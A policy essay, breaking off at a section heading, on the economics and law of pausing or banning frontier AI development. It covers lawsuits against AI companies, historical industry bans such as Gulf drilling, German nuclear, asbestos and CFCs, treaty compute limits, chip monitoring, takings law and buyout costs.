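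Both readings can be true, and several critics accept that Amodei believes what he writes. But the readings imply different behaviour. A company that only wanted to look careful would choose delays that sacrificed little. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, but if it is right, the delay was a far bigger sacrifice than six weeks of pretraining. He explained the sacrifice publicly only in October, so it can't have done much for the company's image at the time.

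The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies that cannot afford to comply. Anthropic's June proposal weakens that argument because its thresholds for revenue and research spending would exempt most such companies. The company's demands for chip controls and action against distillation are more consistent with self-interest, since they would hurt the Chinese developers that undercut its prices, but they also follow from Amodei's fear of authoritarian states.

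Anthropic has taken some positions that could cost it money and that a company focused on protecting itself would avoid. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress does, while much of the industry has spent heavily to prevent that. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have complied with regulation. He repeated his call for slower development after the share sale, when doing so could no longer raise the sale price.

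A company's competitive position should also affect its support for a slowdown. If leaders support one only to preserve their lead, they should lose interest when they fall behind. OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic in the third quarter, yet Amodei's November proposals were more detailed than his September ones. Musk endorsed the idea although his models trail the leaders'. But his endorsement was three words long and included no commitments, and his company rents a great deal of computing capacity to Anthropic.

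Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Being paid by the companies also complicates evaluators' independence. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1bn over five years, according to The American Conservative.

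Some people who want stronger limits take Amodei at his word but think he underestimates how much time safety needs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. The two positions differ enough that a company could sincerely support pacing and still lobby hard against a pause.

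### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Competition law gives the companies a reason to be vague about slowing down. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that Amodei proposed the agreement in his 12 September essay and that his rivals accepted it in their public replies that day.

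The suit relies on the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. Joint safety tests and shared warnings about attacks should usually pass, because each company still decides for itself how fast to develop and what to sell. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers such work lawful, and two former senior competition officials, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, think companies need no exemption for it, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026).

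Companies that agree to slow down are no longer deciding independently. To customers, their agreement resembles a deal between factories to produce less. Courts normally condemn such deals, like price fixing, without asking whether they did any good. Vinson & Elkins warns that the rule of reason is a fragile defence for an agreement to slow down. A good motive may not help much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

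The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Companies can legally slow down at the same time if each decides independently. Musk's reply did not mention any change in his company's plans, and Anthropic and OpenAI have described their training pauses as their own decisions. Naming a common speed or a starting date would have strengthened the case against the companies, so their failure to do so may reflect legal advice as much as a lack of commitment.

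In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin work on shared safety assurances without waiting for an exemption or a law. Both could be right, since Altman was talking about work that each company can do without promising to limit its output.

A pause ordered by the government would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a federal law have not made an agreement with one another. US law also generally protects their right to lobby together for such a law, and the subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By contrast, the White House accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and gives the companies no immunity. A developer that sincerely wanted every rival to stop training would therefore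 have a strong reason to ask Congress for a compulsory pause, but none has done so.

The defendants did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the suit. The court had not decided the case by 19 November, when Legal 500 reviewed it.

### The nonprofits' suit for a freeze

In a second lawsuit, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court on 12 November. They want a judge to bar the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They claim the companies break California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including their computers, and they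 cite cyberattacks involving AI.

Unlike the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, such an order would cover all new models, however little computing they needed, but only from five companies. Chinese developers and smaller American ones could continue, and would have time to gain on the defendants.

The court would decide how long the freeze lasted. If the judge lifted it once the companies had adequate safeguards, it would work as a conditional prohibition, much like the checkpoints that Amodei and Altman have proposed, except that a court would decide when the conditions had been met. The freeze would also remove the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a court order.

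Tom's Guide reported no response from the companies when the nonprofits filed the suit. The filing did not itself stop any training or take any product off the market. If the case gets past its early stages, the companies will have to tell a court whether they oppose every compulsory stop or only one that lets their rivals continue.

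## How other industries fought bans and moratoria

No court or legislature has yet forced the leading AI companies to stop training, but governments have imposed temporary and permanent limits on older industries. If the length of a limit largely determines how hard companies fight it, short moratoria should have met little resistance and permanent bans the most.

The industries also differed in whether they had a profitable substitute, meaning another product or activity that could replace much of the income they would lose. A chemical company that can sell a new refrigerant has a substitute, whereas the owner of a nuclear reactor has none because the reactor has no other use.

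### Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 crew members and causing a huge oil spill. On 28 May the US Department of the Interior suspended the drilling of new wells in more than 500 feet of water for six months. Work stopped on 33 wells that already had permits.

Companies sued ten days later. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana said the plaintiffs owned supply ships and shipyards and together employed more than 11,875 people. At least 19 companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs, but none of the plaintiffs named in the ruling was an oil company. Louisiana's governor and senators had already appealed to the administration.

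Suppliers had more reason to hurry than oil companies did, because oil stays in the ground during a moratorium. Suppose an oil field is worth $1bn and all its income arrives six months late. At a 12 per cent discount rate, the owner loses about $55m, or 5.5 per cent. Now suppose a supply ship brings in $20m a year and costs $12m a year whether it sails or not. Six idle months cost its owner $10m, which is more than a year's profit, and the owner can't recover the lost days later. (These figures are invented.)

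Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after it began. He accepted that a well-reasoned suspension could be lawful but found that officials had not justified this one. Their safety report treated deep water as starting at about 1,000 feet, while the order used 500. Eight of the experts they had consulted publicly rejected a blanket moratorium. Officials had also apparently not considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules. The judge expected the companies to lose contracts and rigs to leave for other parts of the world. He called the effect on the companies and the region "immeasurable" and gave no dollar figure.

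An appeals court refused on 8 July to reinstate the moratorium, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Four days later the department imposed a second one. The district court held the department in contempt for this in February 2011, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), but the appeals court later reversed that finding.

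The department lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, about seven weeks early, after issuing new safety rules. But until the end of February 2011, it did not approve a new well of the kind it had suspended. Although the companies had won in court within a month, the six-month pause lasted about nine months in practice. An AI company that doubts a pause will end on time could point to this case, though the government did eventually let drilling resume.

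### Germany's nuclear reactors

The German case is a more direct comparison because the same companies faced a temporary limit and then a permanent one. In December 2010 the German parliament extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered eight of the country's 17 reactors to shut for three months.

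The power company RWE sued on 1 April over its Biblis A reactor. It stood to lose up to €1m a day in revenue, according to DW's *Nuclear standoff* (2011). Its larger rival E.ON chose not to sue. EnBW doubted that the moratorium was legal but announced that month that it would not go to court, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*.

The eight reactors never restarted. A law of 31 July 2011 cancelled the 12-year extension and set fixed closing dates for every reactor, the last in 2022. E.ON, RWE and Swedish state-owned Vattenfall challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, and Vattenfall also took Germany to international arbitration. EnBW did not join the constitutional challenge, probably because German public bodies own most of it and the court generally does not let such companies claim fundamental rights.

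More companies therefore went to court over the permanent law than over the pause, and they claimed much more money. DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (2016) puts E.ON's claim for the moratorium at €382m and its claim for the phase-out at over €8bn, about 21 times as much. RWE claimed €235m for the moratorium, while analysts put its claim for the phase-out at about €6bn, or 26 times as much. The earlier formula, which compares a ban with a pause of the same scope, gives a ratio of 36 for a three-month pause at a 12 per cent discount rate.

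These ratios are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. E.ON's smaller claim covered only two reactors, and companies have an incentive to claim more than they expect to get. The moratorium claims may also overstate the cost of a real pause. German law limited how much electricity each plant could still produce but set no final date until July 2011. A reactor that stood idle for three months could therefore have produced the same electricity later, and its owner would have lost mainly through delay. E.ON's two reactors were never able to make up the lost production.

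RWE won its case, but too late to reopen Biblis. A court in Hesse ruled in 2013 that the shutdown had been illegal because officials had not properly consulted the company, and Germany's highest administrative court later agreed, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. E.ON and EnBW eventually sued for damages too, and lost in 2016 because they had not challenged the shutdown when it happened. E.ON had argued that a lawsuit would not have reopened its plants in time to prevent the losses. After those rulings, a German company that wants compensation for a short shutdown has a strong reason to sue immediately, even if it would rather not fight the government, so a quick lawsuit is weak evidence of fierce opposition.

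The dispute over the permanent law took ten years. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. The judges ruled that the state had not expropriated the companies, because it had taken nothing for itself or anyone else. But they required a remedy where the new closing dates stopped companies from producing all the electricity that a 2002 law had promised they could, and where companies had lost investments made in the few months when the 12-year extension was in force.

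Parliament passed an amendment meant to provide the remedy, but the Federal Constitutional Court found it inadequate in 2020. The government and the companies settled in March 2021. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* reports that Vattenfall received €1,425m, RWE €880m, EnBW €80m and E.ON €42.5m, and that all four agreed to drop their remaining lawsuits. The total was about an eighth of the roughly €20bn the companies had claimed. About €2.3bn of it compensated RWE and Vattenfall for electricity they could no longer produce in their own plants, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*.

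Money was only one reason the fight ended. Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the environment ministry, thought the price was low because the German energy industry had turned entirely to renewables. He was defending his own government's deal, but the companies had spent a decade building other businesses. They may also have sued for other reasons. Oliver Krischer, a Green politician, called the constitutional cases a pressure tactic to win better terms on the cost of nuclear waste.

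None of the three companies asked the constitutional court to overturn parliament's original 2002 decision to give up nuclear power. That law was as permanent as the 2011 one, but it let owners generate a fixed amount of electricity at each plant or transfer the allowance to newer plants. The companies had accepted those terms, though they later campaigned for the longer lifetimes that parliament granted in 2010. They seem to have objected more to the speed of the 2011 law and to broken promises than to permanence alone.

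### Asbestos

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on asbestos rules in 1979. Asbestos is a fireproof mineral whose dust causes cancer, and manufacturers used it in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation. In July 1989, after studies and hearings, the agency issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages by 1997. It expected the ban to cost $450m to $800m and to save 148 lives over 13 years, or 202 if it gave future lives the same weight as present ones.

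Asbestos producers, trade associations and companies that used the material asked a federal appeals court to overturn the ban. A Canadian mining company joined them, and the governments of Canada and Quebec filed arguments in support. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit refused to consider the Canadian companies' claims because the law concerned the American economy. It ruled for the American companies on 18 October. Three days later, the makers of asbestos-cement pipe announced the victory in an advisory that CertainTeed (1991), a building-materials company, passed on to its staff.

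The ban failed mainly because the law required the agency to use the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk enough. Officials had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation, and had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or at what cost. The companies called the ban the "death penalty alternative". The judges agreed that it was the harshest option, because even a strict safety standard lets a manufacturer invest and stay in business.

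Substitutes were central to the ruling. The judges wanted stronger evidence for banning products that had no substitute yet, and they did not accept the EPA's argument that a ban would itself lead companies to invent one. They found the ban on asbestos brakes for new cars reasonable in itself, since nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes. They worried more about replacement brakes for older cars, because mechanics would be fitting other materials to systems designed for asbestos, and drivers might die if the brakes worked less well.

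The ban on asbestos pipe was harder to defend. The agency itself estimated that it would cost $128m to $227m and save about three lives, which was about 28 per cent of the cost of the whole ban but only about 2 per cent of the lives saved. The likely replacements, plastic and iron pipe, also carried cancer risks, which the agency had not properly studied. Water companies could buy these instead, but that did not help a manufacturer whose factory could make only asbestos pipe.

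After the companies won, asbestos remained illegal only in flooring felt, rollboard, three kinds of paper and any new use, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. Rothschild (2024) writes that the chemical safety law was long considered a dead letter after the ruling. The EPA did not try again to ban a chemical before Congress removed the law's "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024, the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that the United States still imported.

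By then the industry had lost most of its American market anyway. So many sick workers had sued asbestos companies that Johns-Manville, once the largest, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Winning the case against the ban did not protect producers from lawsuits or falling demand.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It argued that the theory was unproven, but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful.

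Companies that used CFCs in spray cans gave them up quite easily because other propellants were already available and often cheaper. S. C. Johnson, which makes household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and the United States banned them in most sprays in 1978. But no good replacement for CFCs in refrigeration was on the market. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to cap total production, DuPont and hundreds of other producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The Reagan administration let the proposal lapse, and DuPont scaled back its search for alternatives.

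DuPont changed its position in stages. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The alliance and DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, and DuPont said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

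DuPont still opposed a complete end to CFC production. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the science did not justify one. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments later brought the phase-out deadline forward, and US production for most uses stopped at the end of 1995.

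DuPont resisted for about 12 years before it accepted limits on CFCs and nearly 14 before it accepted a phase-out. CFCs brought in about $600m a year, only about 2 per cent of its sales. DuPont also had the laboratories to develop replacements that would sell for several times the price. A ban would force customers to buy them, so the company could expect to earn back at least part of what it lost.

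Profit was probably not DuPont's only motive. The prospect of substitutes explains why the company could afford to agree, but does not by itself explain why it did so in that particular month. The final change came within days of new scientific evidence, and DuPont had promised to respond to such evidence. The company also faced possible lawsuits and feared that the United States would act alone, leaving foreign rivals free to sell CFCs.

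### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another, a method called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone some of these experiments, including those that would give bacteria genes from animal viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers seem to have complied almost universally. The pause lasted about seven months, until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 to let most of the work resume under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

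There was no biotechnology industry to object to the pause. Genentech, the first company built on gene splicing, opened in 1976. Scientists could also continue all their other research during the pause, so most of them lost little more than time. Gene splicing did have some commercial prospects, though. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and the licences eventually earned more than $250m.

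Scientists had voluntarily paused some recombinant DNA research, but they evidently did not want a regulator with the power to stop them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against them, and none became law.

### Does duration predict resistance?

The table sorts the cases by how long the limit was meant to last and whether the people it affected had something else profitable to do. CFCs and asbestos appear twice because their classification changed over time or differed between products.

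| Intended duration | Profitable substitute | No profitable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Recombinant DNA, 1974 (scientists could do other research) | Gulf drilling, 2010; Germany's three-month moratorium, 2011 |
| Permanent | CFCs in sprays, 1978; other CFCs from about 1986; asbestos in new cars' brakes | Other CFCs before 1986; asbestos pipe; Germany's phase-out law, 2011 |

Companies fought every limit in the right-hand column, including two that were supposed to last six months or less. Every limit that the affected people accepted or helped write is in the left-hand column. In these cases, the existence of a substitute predicted resistance better than the limit's intended duration did.

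CFCs provide the clearest evidence that substitutes affect industry opposition, because DuPont changed its position even though the proposed limits were permanent throughout. The effect of duration is clearest in Germany, where the same companies made far larger claims against a permanent law than against a three-month stop. Fights over permanent limits also lasted longer. Those over asbestos, CFCs and German reactors went on for a decade or more, while the government lifted the drilling moratorium in less than five months. Part of that difference exists because companies have no reason to keep fighting a limit that has ended.

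Earlier investment also mattered, mainly when the asset had no other use. A reactor costs a great deal to build and relatively little to run, so closing it early means losing years of high profit. In the Gulf, shipyards and local crews could not move elsewhere, though the supply ships could in principle. DuPont, by contrast, could use its chemists, its sales staff and some of its factories to make and sell the new refrigerants.

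Five cases can't show how much each factor matters. They are well known partly because they led to court rulings or treaties, while limits that companies quietly accepted left fewer records. The harms also differed widely. An oil well was still leaking into the Gulf when companies sued. Asbestos kills decades after exposure, and nobody had died in a recombinant DNA experiment. The ease of suing affected the outcome too. The same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled against the government in both the drilling and asbestos cases, and another court might have decided differently.

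The cases also provide no common measure of how strongly companies resisted. Damages claims show how much money companies wanted. The length of a dispute depends partly on how slow the courts are, and a company that wins quickly may look less determined than one that fights for ten years and loses. None of the rulings records what companies spent on lobbying.

### Where superintelligence belongs in the table

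A ban on superintelligence alone would be permanent, and current AI products might serve as the substitute for superintelligence. If those products are profitable enough, developers could keep their staff, data centres and customers, and the ban would belong in the same category as CFCs after 1986.

The main difficulty is scale, because DuPont gave up about 2 per cent of its sales, while the invented company described earlier would lose 70 per cent of its value. Anthropic's existing business was worth only about a third of its share price in November, and investors who have paid for superintelligence may not see a profitable chatbot as a replacement. But DuPont had to withdraw a product that customers were already buying, while AI developers would give up income they have never received.

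The German judges gave little protection to the 12-year extension, because lawmakers had granted it only months earlier and the companies had done nothing to earn it. They gave more protection to money the companies had invested because of it. By the same reasoning, an AI company would have a weak claim to profits it hoped to make from superintelligence and a stronger one for a data centre that a ban made useless. American courts need not follow this approach, and most AI data centres could still serve customers under a narrow ban.

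Competition could also make permitted AI a less profitable substitute than DuPont's new refrigerants. DuPont expected few rivals to be able to make them. Under a permanent ceiling on AI capability, the leaders could no longer move ahead, so followers could catch up. Prices would probably then fall, which might leave frontier developers with a large but not very profitable market. Followers would have less to fear from the ceiling, since they would only need to reach it.

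The answer also depends on the company and the version of the ban. Safe Superintelligence has no other product, so for that company even a narrow ban is comparable to a ban on asbestos pipe. If the law also prohibited AI that builds AI, developers that rely on such AI would find the permitted products a poorer substitute.

A broad pause on training is closer to the drilling moratorium. Developers could still sell their current models, much as oil companies could still pump from existing wells, but companies that had prepared for new work would lose income immediately. The drilling case suggests that suppliers might sue before developers do, since the owner of a new data centre with large debts and one customer would be in a similar position to the owner of an idle supply ship.

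Opponents would find it harder to win such a case if Congress imposed the limit. The courts blocked the drilling moratorium and the asbestos ban because officials had not justified their decisions well enough under existing laws. A court can't strike down an act of Congress for that reason, so companies would need to argue that it violated the Constitution. But the Sanders–Casar bill would have a new department write detailed rules, and companies could challenge those rules as the asbestos industry challenged the EPA's. The bill's pause would end only when the department had set clear rules, so a company that persuaded a court to throw them out might make the pause last longer.

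## Terms that could weaken opposition to a permanent ban

Companies in other industries accepted permanent limits when they could still sell something else at a profit. Resistance to a ban on superintelligence may therefore depend less on whether the ban is permanent than on what companies could keep. Legislators could exempt current AI products, let chip sales continue, compensate shareholders or delay the ban's start.

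### Exempting current and specialised models

A narrow ban mainly protects developers that already earn money from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a ban in a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Companies could keep running existing models, and a technical body could approve exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The prohibition is conditional and would last until superintelligence was safe to build, possibly for decades. To investors it would look much like a permanent ban, because at a 12 per cent discount rate a 20-year delay cuts the present value of the income at stake by about 90 per cent.

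ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* also favours prohibiting superintelligence itself. It argues that a domestic ban on new data centres restricts only one part of the supply chain and leaves foreign developers free to continue. A ban on superintelligence would also give data centre owners less reason to join the opposition.

It is hard to define the banned systems in a way that companies trust and cannot evade. In Shapira's recorded debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that any legal definition of superintelligence would ban systems people want. He expects that by about 2030 an AI will have largely solved mathematics, write better code than any human and speed up AI research, without threatening humanity. A developer that shares his forecast would expect a ban to cost it the income from such a system.

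His opponent, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could instead require developers to convince independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small, as drug companies must. Ball objected that aviation regulators check an aircraft's parts and don't ask its maker to prove that it will never crash. He also feared that industries threatened by AI would use a powerful regulator to block useful products. Tegmark's approach avoids the need for a definition, but a company would not know in advance which future products it could sell.

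Scher and colleagues base their limit on computing power, which officials can measure before anyone knows what a model can do. Their treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar pause. Developers could keep selling larger models trained before the treaty, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further. Their products would therefore improve little, but their rivals would face the same limit.

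A fixed limit also becomes looser as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, a 60-fold improvement each year, the same drop would take about seven months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and a company that had built its business just below it could lose part of that business each time. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately, for 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk.

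Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, partly because developers could switch to methods that need far less computing. These restrictions would make the ban harder to evade, but they would threaten work that companies regard as ordinary product development.

### Letting chip sales continue

Chipmakers would lose less if customers could still buy chips to run permitted models. Under the treaty, officials would track chip sales between member countries but normally approve them. Data centres could remain in private hands, although inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

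Chip equipment makers would get less protection. Each sale of their machines would need approval from the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block it. Chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a similar system in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further, proposing access to advanced chips as a reward for accepting oversight. Developers that refused could not get enough chips for a frontier training run. This would give developers a reason to comply, but chipmakers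 could lose some customers.

The weakness of all these plans is that chips that run existing models can also train new ones. Barnett notes that if governments don't trust the monitoring, they may switch the chips off and let rival states check that they are off, which would also end the income from running models. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors inside data centres. They think secure controls built into the chips would take another two to five years to develop.

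Continued chip sales also leave a government less time to stop a violation. If the stock of chips grew by a hypothetical 50 per cent a year, a training run that takes a violator 100 days now could take 13 days in five years with the same share of the stock. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying chips and their supply chain would be safer, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They would keep the chips to preserve the use of current AI and make the treaty politically easier to accept.

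### When US law requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the US government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and this would clearly apply if officials seized chips or shares. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take chips, with compensation, and gather them into monitored sites. In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the government take half of AI companies' stock, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that doing so without payment would violate the clause.

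A ban on superintelligence would let companies keep their property but make some of it less valuable. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains how courts treat such rules. The government generally has to pay the owner if a rule eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. If some value remains, courts apply a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action.

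The rule for total losses would rarely help an AI company. A frontier developer with products on sale would keep much of its business under a narrow ban. Safe Superintelligence would lose nearly everything, but its chips and cash would still be worth something. A company might argue that the relevant property is its secret research on superintelligence, which a ban could make worthless. The Takings Clause covers intangible property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. But judges disagree about whether that rule applies to anything except land. Musser describes a case about tobacco companies' secret formulas in which two judges ruled for the companies but disagreed on whether it did.

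Most claims would therefore depend on the Penn Central test, which comes from a case in which New York City stopped a railway company from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The company received no compensation, partly because it could still run the station as before. The judges considered the whole property, not just the space above the roof, and cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75 and 87.5 per cent of their property's value without compensation. The invented company would lose 70 per cent under a permanent ban, which is less than in either of those cases.

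AI investors would also struggle to show that a ban had upset reasonable expectations. Executives have warned for years that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that government action could hurt the company. Data-centre owners would have a stronger case, much as German utilities did for money they had already invested.

Profits from a product that nobody has built have even less protection. Traders challenged a federal ban on selling Native American artifacts that contained parts of protected birds, including artifacts they already owned. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that banning the sale of lawfully acquired property is not in itself a taking, even if the ban prevents the most profitable use. The traders could keep the artifacts and had lost only expected profits, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Andrus v. Allard*. A developer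 that may keep its chips and models but not build superintelligence is in a similar position, except that it never had the banned product to sell.

Marien (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the 2024 law that ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. He argues that the government owes no compensation for banning foreign web services, though he finds little guidance on how the Penn Central test applies to intangible assets or national security. The courts could also change direction. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, observes that governments usually do better under the Penn Central test than under fixed rules, but that the current Supreme Court increasingly prefers fixed rules when it sides with property owners.

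Congress could limit the legal risk by including a procedure for companies to claim compensation. Musser notes that an appeals court struck down the whole tobacco law, which had no such procedure. The Supreme Court, he adds, accepted a pesticide law that sent disputes to arbitration. Judges have also excused governments from paying for some emergency measures and given states more freedom to protect public health. A court might extend that reasoning to superintelligence, but none has yet had to decide.

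### What a buyout would cost

Congress could still pay shareholders to weaken their opposition. Better Than Random's *Wind of change* estimates that buying half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would cost more than $1trn, and warns that borrowing so much would push up bond yields. Anthropic was worth about $1.4trn at its November share sale and OpenAI close to $1trn in September, so buying those two outright would cost about $2.4trn, or roughly $7,000 for each American. At an assumed interest rate of 5 per cent, the government would pay $120bn a year in interest.

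Compensating shareholders for a narrow ban would cost less, because they would keep the permitted business. Anthropic's existing income, at its third-quarter pace, accounted for about $480bn of its value, and expected growth accounted for the other $920bn. If half of that growth depended on superintelligence, the government would owe Anthropic's shareholders $460bn. Nobody outside a company can measure that share, so companies would have an incentive to exaggerate it. German utilities claimed about eight times what the government eventually paid them.

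The government would have to pay the invented company $473bn, or 80 per cent of its loss from the ban, to make a permanent ban no more costly to it than a two-year pause. Smaller payments would still weaken the financial motive to lobby, but they could create new opponents among taxpayers. A levy on permitted AI would spare taxpayers, but a levy of 10 per cent on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would take about 68 years to raise $460bn. Shareholders would also bear much of the levy meant to compensate them.

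Trump prefers that companies transfer shares to the government voluntarily, which could complicate a buyout. The Cato Institute estimates that his administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies, according to Fortune (2026). If the government owned part of Anthropic, it would have fewer outside shareholders to pay, but it would lose money on its own shares by banning superintelligence.

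Promising compensation also encourages the investment that a ban is meant to stop. In a hypothetical case, a project costs $10bn and will be worth $15bn if superintelligence stays legal and nothing if the government bans it. If the chance of a ban is 50%, the project is worth $7.5bn on average, and an investor should refuse. If the government promises to refund the $10bn after a ban, the average rises to $12.5bn and the project goes ahead. Congress could avoid this by refunding only money spent before a fixed date, provided investors believed it would never move the date.

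Legal scholars disagree about when the government should compensate owners if the Constitution does not clearly require it. The Civitas Institute rejects the distinction between seizing property and regulating it, and wants compensation to rise with the amount taken. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *legal theory*, Frank Michelman would have judges count the "demoralization costs" of refusing to pay, including future production lost because other investors fear the same treatment. That fear would partly serve the purpose of a superintelligence ban, but it would do harm if it also discouraged investment in medicine or energy. This is a reason to refund at least what companies have already spent on chips and buildings.

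### Giving advance notice

Advance notice of a ban would mainly help companies with large fixed costs, such as Anthropic with its long compute commitments, and the lenders that finance their data centres. For example, a developer might have to pay $10bn a year for computing capacity for five years, but be able to recover only $4bn a year by renting it out after a ban (these figures are also invented). An immediate ban would cost it $21.6bn at a 12 per cent discount rate. With three years' notice, it would lose money only in the last two years, and the cost would fall to $7.2bn. Notice would do little to preserve its hopes of building superintelligence, which would still end when the ban began.

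If models trained before the ban may stay on sale, each developer will want to beat that deadline by finishing the strongest model it can while training is still legal. A notice period long enough to help with contracts could also give someone time to build superintelligence. Governments might rush too. Barnett warns that states expecting a global prohibition may stockpile chips to run secret AI programmes afterwards.

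Scher and colleagues therefore give countries only 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and put them under monitoring. They also consider a staged version that would cover sites with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Staging would help inspectors who need time to organise, but it would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

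A legislature could instead stop the largest training runs immediately and give companies several years to wind down their contracts. Developers could use the contracted capacity to serve customers in the meantime, but they could not gain an exemption for a new model by rushing to finish it. Companies might still fight the ban, as the owners of Germany's last reactors fought the law that gave them 11 years to close.

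### A ban now or a pause first

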